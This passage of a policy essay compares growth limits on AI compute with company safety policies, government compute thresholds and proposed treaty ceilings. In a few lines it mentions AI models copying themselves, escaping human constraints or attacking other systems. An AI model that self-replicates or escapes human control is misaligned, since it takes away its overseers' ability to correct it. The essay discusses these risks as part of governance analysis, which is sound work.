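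A growth limit caps compute by date, regardless of test results. If a developer wanted to train a model with ten times as much compute as its last one, a limit of 2x a year would make it wait more than three years, even if the model were harmless. Under Anthropic's policy, it could start at once and would stop only if a test showed signs of danger. However, a growth limit would also delay a model with a danger that nobody had thought to test for, which a safety policy would allow.

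### A test after every fourfold rise

The part of Anthropic's first policy closest to a growth rule was its schedule of tests. Staff would test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during training, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Anthropic tracked effective compute through a model's performance, for example at predicting text it had not seen.

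The tests were supposed to warn of danger early, with a safety margin of 6x in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, any test from 100 units upward should detect that it is getting close. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and gets the warning when it tests again at 396. Effective compute can then grow by another 1.5x before reaching 600, so Anthropic could keep training while its staff ran the tests.

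Safety thresholds don't limit speed, because a company that grows faster only has to test more often. The table shows this for three growth rates. The 9x rate comes from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise 3x a year. Anthropic describes 81x as double that pace because it fits two years of 9x growth into one.

| Growth in effective compute | Time between 4x tests | Time to grow another 1.5x | Growth in six months |
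|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 24 months | 7 months | 1.4x |
| 9x a year | 7.6 months | 2.2 months | 3x |
| 81x a year | 3.8 months | 1.1 months | 9x |

A limit of 2x a year would allow only the case in the first row. Anthropic's policy allowed all three, provided testing found no warning signs. The speed of growth still affects how well the checks work, because at 81x a year testers would have about a month to finish before the safety margin ran out. In practice, training compute grows less steadily than this, so one large run could use up the margin sooner.

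Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need more frequent tests, perhaps after every 2x increase. Instead, in October 2024, it kept the 4x interval and lengthened the three-month interval to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the 6x margin, saying the science of testing was too immature to show how large a margin should be.

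By July 2026 the main text of Anthropic's policy no longer included the compute interval, which had let a model grow at most 4x between tests. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report, a public assessment of its models' dangers, every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A model growing 81x a year could grow 9x between reports six months apart, and whether the public learned of this sooner would depend on what Anthropic considered significant. Anthropic may well test more often than it reports.

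The policies later included the pace of progress as a warning sign. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for the automation of AI research. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. It clarified in July 2026 that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to closer monitoring and more ambitious security research, but not necessarily to slower growth.

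OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is stricter. One of its signs of critical danger is a whole generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This rule concerns speed, but it applies only after progress has become extremely fast.

### How the policies spread

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. The company graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and promised to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. It could continue developing models whose risk was high or lower.

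Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The company aimed to test its models after every 6x rise in effective compute, a wider interval than Anthropic's. If a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model below that level.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve policies that existed by late 2025. The first shared element it lists is capability thresholds, and none of the elements is a limit on yearly growth.

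### Why a conditional promise was easier to make

METR designed the policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop only where dangerous abilities appeared. Someone who expected no danger would therefore give up little by accepting a policy, because they would expect never to have to stop. A growth limit is harder to sell to such a person because it costs the developer money as soon as it takes effect, whether or not the danger is real.

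A company could also adopt a safety policy alone. When Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, it chose its own thresholds and didn't need OpenAI or Google to agree. The collective limit that OpenAI had suggested would have needed its rivals' agreement. A company that capped only its own growth would have fallen behind if the others kept going, whereas under a safety policy it might never have to pause.

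METR hoped that companies would learn which tests and safeguards worked, and that governments could later draw on this experience. That has partly happened. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic (2026) counts these requirements among its policy's successes.

METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. It thought cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an exception. A developer that had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, could in some cases keep scaling if its rivals' work was too dangerous. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first exception was narrower, covering only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about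 to cause a global catastrophe.

### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling

In the autumn of 2023, as Britain prepared to host the first international AI safety summit, ControlAI, a campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, and Connor Leahy's company Conjecture objected that responsible scaling let companies keep scaling by default. A developer could continue without proof of safety unless it found evidence of danger. If its tests were poor, it could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

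METR had acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that researchers might not be able to build tests that caught early warnings without constant false alarms. Anthropic's policy left the company to judge its own test results. If Anthropic decided that an alarm had been too cautious, it could write new tests and resume training, although its board had to approve the change.

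Siméon Campos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, made a related criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that other industries first decide how much risk is acceptable, and that the AI companies had skipped this step. Anthropic had defined a catastrophe, for example as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not said what probability of one it would accept.

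Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that people calling for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling was a concrete proposal and "basically necessary as a first step". This was a fair criticism of the pause letter, but less fair to Nardo's proposal, which set a yearly target.

Paul Christiano, who had developed much of the idea behind METR's proposal, was more cautious. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (24 October), he wrote that good policies could greatly reduce the risk, and that even early ones like Anthropic's made a pause more likely. He thought a lasting global pause, enforced by governments and extended to hardware, would reduce the risk further but would be politically difficult and costly. He also expected the policies to help bring about regulation,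 and would have had serious reservations about them if he had expected them to hinder it.

Christiano, one of the main designers of safety thresholds, also wrote that governments that shared his view of the danger might limit how fast the effective training compute of frontier models grew. This would give society more time to adapt and make surprises less likely. He therefore saw no conflict between safety thresholds and a growth limit, but he presented the limit as something for governments to impose.

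Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR present the idea, called responsible scaling a good compromise with people who were less worried than he was. On 26 October METR edited its proposal because some readers feared it would seem to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause. In the edited version, METR wrote that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation, "now or in the future".

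### What became of the promises to stop

All three companies have since made their promises depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic's change was the largest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the policy's second version had already added a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

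Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This hadn't happened yet, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

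The thresholds had also proved hard to use. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had expected to need at higher levels were also more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest security standard "currently not possible".

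Williams and Freund also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when a collective limit would be most useful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

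According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that companies' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, were also critical at first but came to prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

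Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had said it would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). It would also consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, though it had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, praised the clearer structure but said the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The promise to halt development at the critical level remained. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

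Google DeepMind had moved in the same direction in February 2025. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2026 it strengthened its security standard for misuse risks and added a new kind of capability level to track. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the new version an improvement but found that it still relied on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

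Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It described the delay as voluntary and not a response to any incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

### Did safety thresholds displace growth limits?

Safety thresholds may have drawn attention away from growth limits. After 2023, companies and lawmakers put much of their effort into defining dangerous abilities and requiring safeguards against them. A company that was asked about the speed of its work could point to a published policy and say that it would stop if necessary. METR's readers had worried about a similar problem, that such policies would take the place of regulation and an immediate pause.

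But no leading company is known to have drafted a growth limit, proposed a rate to a rival or tried a limit on its own. In July 2023, two months after OpenAI's post on superintelligence and two months before Anthropic's policy, OpenAI and other leading companies made eight voluntary commitments coordinated by the White House. OpenAI's published list includes testing for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting what models can and can't do. None of the eight concerns the growth of compute or capability, so the companies had left growth limits out before any of them had a safety policy to offer instead.

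The later revisions also suggest that a growth limit was never a realistic option for one company alone. By 2026 Anthropic was unwilling to keep even a conditional promise to stop unless its rivals made similar ones. A growth limit would have slowed the company every year, including years when its tests found nothing dangerous. The companies may have discussed a shared limit privately, but nothing public suggests that they came close to agreeing on one.

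A company could have both kinds of rule, and Anthropic has begun to consider the pace of development separately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable but wanted AI development to slow down. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had acknowledged in October that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the pace of development. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its safety policy as current, and that version sets no limit on how fast its models may improve.

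## Why did governments choose fixed compute thresholds?

President Joe Biden issued the first national rule with a training-compute threshold on 30 October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic published its safety policy. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws with similar thresholds. These are all reporting thresholds, so a developer whose model exceeds one takes on extra duties but may continue training. Compute is a rough guide to danger, but defenders of the thresholds argue that it is good enough for choosing which models to examine.

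### What each rule requires

| Rule | Figure | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force, with these duties since August 2025 |
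| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, undergo yearly audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for the strictest duties | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
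| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations, with a similar revenue condition | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with duties due to start in January 2027 |

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about any large training run they were carrying out or planning. They also had to describe how they protected the run and the finished model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Owners of computing clusters with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about a month to reach the training-run threshold of 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds are fairly consistent.

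Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another order, published in the Federal Register at the end of January 2025, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can then try to show that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users.

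SB 1047 came closest to a restriction, because it would have stopped developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. But the model's size determined only whether the law applied, and a developer that managed the risk could have kept scaling. When Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on "the system's actual risks", according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, so he may have objected more to the duties than to the number.

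### Reasons in the official texts

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. The official texts are clearer about what the thresholds were for. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The order's stated aim was to "ensure and verify" that safe and reliable AI remained available. Until official guidance on red-teaming was ready, companies were to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself or make it easier to acquire biological weapons, find software flaws or influence real events.

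The EU wanted to cover models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Its law uses 10^25 FLOP as a sign that a model has reached that level, and requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary to reflect "the state of the art".

Later American documents cite economic growth and international competition as reasons. Trump's Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order will keep the United States the global leader in AI innovation. These statements help explain why the Trump administration hasn't limited the pace of development, but they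 are poor evidence about why Biden chose a reporting threshold three years earlier.

The 2026 order refers to "adversaries" and "global AI dominance" without naming China, but analysts mention China explicitly. When the administration restricted two companies' new models in June, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Critics would presumably raise the same objection to a limit on compute growth every year it was in force.

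Biden's legal powers may also have shaped his order, though its text doesn't say so. The government had long used the Defense Production Act to collect information from companies, but a president needs authority from Congress to create a licensing system. A reporting requirement was therefore much easier to introduce than a limit on training.

### The case for a first filter

The fullest defense of the thresholds came after governments had chosen them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the best available measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully and can estimate the compute before training starts, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing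 the model or its data.

Compute is also harder to fake than a test score, because a developer who cuts training compute and changes nothing else will usually get a worse model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, counting only chip rental for the final run.

They readily admitted that compute was a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They therefore wanted to use a compute threshold to select models for testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards developers needed. European law already used a similar filter for online platforms, which take on extra duties once they have 45 million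 monthly users in the EU.

This is also why Heim and Koessler thought notification needs less evidence than restriction. Regulators were acting because large models might be dangerous, not on proof that they were. Heim and Koessler thought a cruder measure should have consequences that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time to paperwork and testing, and can later drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

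*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to preselect models for tests, reports and incident monitoring. It adds that influential scholars in China have called for them too. An early draft of a Chinese AI law, written by scholars, lists training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", which would need stronger safety measures.

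### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She noted that smaller models increasingly beat much larger ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion parameters. Developers had found better data, better training methods and ways to improve a model's answers after training, and a count of training operations doesn't capture these improvements well.

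The gap between the two models is smaller in compute than in parameters. Llama 3 had less than a twentieth as many parameters as Falcon, but it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Meta used about a fifth as much compute. That still supports Hooker's point, since the newer model did better with less. But both models were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the most dangerous abilities will first appear in the largest models.

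Her second objection was that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, and researchers often base them on fewer than 100 models. The laws predict some skills fairly well, such as writing code, and others badly. If the dangerous level is unknown, a regulator can't tell whether 10^26 is too high or too low. When Hooker wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold, although existing models already caused harm through bias, false information and leaks of private data.

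Hooker also complained that the laws didn't define precisely enough how to count compute, for example when a developer split a model's training into separate stages. The EU's explanatory text suggests including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and developers repeat it many times. That advice is now outdated because developers spend far more compute on the later stages that teach models to reason.

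*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further ways around a threshold: a developer can give a finished model more time to work on each answer, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Both can raise a model's abilities without taking its own training compute over the threshold.

### Replies to Hooker

Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had identified real problems but had misunderstood the purpose of the thresholds. They saw the thresholds as a filter, which can be useful even if it flags some harmless models. Missing dangerous models does more damage, so they suggested other criteria, such as test results or the number of users, to help catch those.

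Transformer defended the thresholds against critics by arguing that measuring danger directly would require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that were very unlikely to be dangerous. Large companies could afford these tests, but many startups could not. Transformer also pointed out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though some small models beat some larger ones. It suggested testing all models above the level of GPT-4 and raising the threshold if the next generation proved harmless.

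This is a strong defense of rules that only require tests and reports. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepted it, calling Biden's threshold a plausible first draft for making sure that four leading developers talked to the government. But it expected compute thresholds to be ineffective in any rule that imposed real costs on developers.

A limit on compute growth would be much more burdensome, because it would delay even harmless models. Heim and Koessler wrote that compute alone should generally not decide which safeguards a developer needs, so their defense of thresholds gives little support to a rule that uses compute alone to decide whether a run may go ahead. They made some allowance for precautions, and for stricter rules that affect only a few rich companies. Supporters of a growth limit could also answer that they need only the weaker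 assumption that slower growth in compute means slower growth in capability, and don't need to know the exact level at which models become dangerous.

### How a fixed number ages

In April 2025 about 30 public models had passed the EU's figure and two had passed 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many would follow. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1x a year and that developers would spend 30 to 40% of it on training models for release. They then divided this among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are their middle estimates:

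| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| All models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of the year | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The forecast's 90% ranges for the end of 2028 are wide, running from 103 to 306 models above the EU's figure and from 45 to 148 above 10^26. In a retrospective test on 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell within the method's ranges, which is some reason to trust it. The forecast covers models released anywhere in the world, so not all of them will be subject to European or American law.

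Epoch AI used a different method and forecast over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Even if investment stalled and only one or two developers kept training the largest models, it expected 61. If investment boomed and spread to more companies, it expected 528. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

Falling prices add to the problem. Heim and Koessler cited an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost less than $9 million after a little over six years. A threshold that once applied only to the richest companies would then cover many ordinary ones. The revenue condition in SB 53 partly solves this, because a small company can pass 10^26 without facing the strictest duties.

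Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also bring more small developers within reach of that ability, and a lower threshold would burden them all. Heim and Koessler didn't think it was obvious which way the threshold should move.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest existing model. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would identify the largest model at the start of each three-month period, and any new model with at least a tenth of that model's compute would face extra reporting. The number of models covered would stay at about 15 a year (last row of the table), so a regulator could plan its staffing.

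Hooker similarly proposed that regulators rank each year's models on an index of several risk measures, with compute as at most one of them, and examine the top 5 to 10%. She compared this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income and so rises with it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, also recommended thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

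A relative threshold can stop covering a model when someone else trains a bigger one, even though the model is no safer than before. At the 5x yearly growth that Epoch AI measures, a model that was the world's largest would be only a tenth the size of the largest about 17 months later. A new developer could then train a model of the same size without any of the duties that the first developer had. Kumar and Manning wrote that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. To apply a relative threshold, a regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest model used, and companies often keep that secret.

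A relative threshold rises each year, as a growth limit does, but it doesn't restrict growth. It rises only because developers have already trained a larger model. If they increased their compute a hundredfold in a year, the threshold would increase a hundredfold too.

The laws leave the updating to officials. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to revise the technical conditions regularly, though the order didn't last long enough for this to matter much. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53.

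The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler read the law as aimed at the most advanced models at any given time, which would mean raising the figure as the frontier advances. If the figure had kept pace with 5x yearly growth since the Act entered into force in August 2024, it would now be about 4 × 10^26. As far as is known, the Commission has not changed it. The Act would also let the Commission lower the figure if better algorithms made smaller models as capable as today's leading models.

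### The American order of June 2026

By 2026 the US federal government had moved away from using compute as a measure. Trump called off the signing of an order on advanced AI planned for 21 May, saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

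The order contains no compute figure. Officials instead use a classified set of benchmarks to test models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or approval for developing or releasing new models.

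The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary program has gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. The government soon acted without a company's consent, using export controls on 12 June to require Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Access returned on 1 July.

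Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. Stratfor reported that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration.

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary program had become an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion and said the administration had reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's approach a "shadow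 AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

These measures show that the government was willing to delay a powerful model, despite its statements about innovation. But they restricted access to finished models for weeks at a time, and left the companies free to train the next ones. They were also much less predictable than a limit on compute growth would be, because a company can calculate in advance whether a planned run would exceed a published limit, but not how a model will do on a classified test.

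### The United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what these would be. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put this in a written statement after the talks.

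An incident channel could help if a dangerous model escaped or attacked another country's systems, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. Negotiators would probably need some regular contact of this kind before they could discuss a shared limit, and a dialogue gives them a place to propose one.

The Chinese government and Communist Party have expressed growing concern about AI at home. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Similar concerns were behind OpenAI's 2023 proposals, but China isn't known to have responded by proposing a limit on the growth of compute or capability.

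### Does any official text mention a growth rate?

None of the laws, orders or government statements described here is known to limit the yearly growth of compute or capability. Trump's unpublished framework could, though nothing reported about it suggests so. If passed, the draft SAFE AI Act would let officials require limits on growth. Among the rules governments have adopted, the closest thing to a schedule is the EU's power to update its compute threshold, but the Commission would use it to keep up with frontier models, not to control how fast they advance.

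## What compute limits have treaty campaigners proposed?

Between 2023 and 2025, campaigners seeking stricter rules than governments had adopted put forward several international AI agreements. Most would ban training runs above a compute ceiling until someone could show that larger ones were safe, and several would let officials lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. None is known to schedule yearly increases in the ceiling, so they are not growth limits like the one OpenAI suggested.

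ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* in 2023. An open letter that year, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, listed what such a treaty should contain. PauseAI (2024), a protest movement, published its own proposal, and ControlAI followed with the plan *A Narrow Path*. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher ceiling in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

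| Proposal | Ceiling on training | Direction | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | Down as algorithms improve, with a possible end once safety is shown | Member countries, then an international agency |
| Open letter | No figure in its list of demands | Down as algorithms improve | Left to the treaty |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters, or expected abilities beyond GPT-4 | Fixed, with exceptions for models of guaranteed safety | An agency approves individual runs |
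| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Down for better algorithms, up if shown to be safe | An international agency, with its members |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Either way | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

*A Narrow Path* doesn't fit the table well because, as Aguirre describes it, the plan relies more on categorical prohibitions than on graduated limits. It would also send all frontier development through a single international body. Aguirre endorsed the plan but thought it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

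The FLOP figures aren't fully comparable either. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most of their training at lower precision, so inspectors would need a conversion rule. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the raw number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is larger. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, Aguirre's *Appendixes* also count the large model's training toward the small one's total, which would prevent one common way around a threshold.

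### Why a ceiling may have to fall

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves each year. After three years it falls to an eighth, so a run of 10^24 FLOP does what 8 × 10^24 did at the start. To hold capability constant, officials would have to cut a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP to 1.25 × 10^23. In the formula for a growth limit, g would be one half.

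Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match an earlier run of 2.7 × 10^25, and a ceiling of 10^24 would have to drop below 4 × 10^22 to remain as strict. Progress also sometimes jumps ahead of the average. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of progress. A schedule that lowered the ceiling by a third or a half each year would fall behind after a similar discovery.

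This may be why none of the drafts specifies a rate of decrease. Miotti and Wasil propose that member countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and that an agency later take over the reviews. The open letter calls only for "a procedure to lower these over time".

A compute limit becomes harder to enforce as it is lowered. PauseAI expects that developers will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, and even the improvement of chips, but it doesn't propose lowering its 10^25 limit as training becomes more efficient. Both restrictions would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few dozen data centers.

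The ceiling might also speed up the progress that weakens it, much as Hwang had warned about limited access to chips. Commenters on *On the Gladstone Report*, a LessWrong post about an earlier set of policy recommendations, made the same point about legal limits on FLOP. One commenter expected compute rules to be ineffective in the medium term but thought they might gain a few years.

### Ceilings tied to proof of safety

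PauseAI would allow training beyond its limit only if developers could guarantee that the model was safe. It accepts that they may never be able to, in which case the ban would be permanent. An agency would also have to approve much smaller training runs, such as those for models with more than 1 billion parameters. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion.

Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP exceeded every training run known when he proposed it, so it would not have stopped anyone at first. It would probably stop some developers now, because training Grok 4 in 2025 took about half that much compute, and at 5x growth a year the largest runs would pass the ceiling about five months after one of that size.

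He chose a high ceiling because he wanted it mainly to prevent a runaway superintelligence. Licensing and strict legal liability would deal with less extreme systems. He also proposed limiting how fast a finished model may run to 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many of these proposals use as a unit. Without this second limit, a company could stay within the training limit and then run its model on an enormous number of chips.

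This might start, in Aguirre's example, with the American government asking companies to stop any run that might exceed the ceiling, then negotiating with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency could later lower the ceiling to offset better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". No developer can offer such guarantees for a frontier model today, so the ceiling would be far more likely to fall than rise.

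In image recognition, the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. Aguirre admits that if the same were true of the most capable systems, a limit on compute "would not be a useful one for very long".

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

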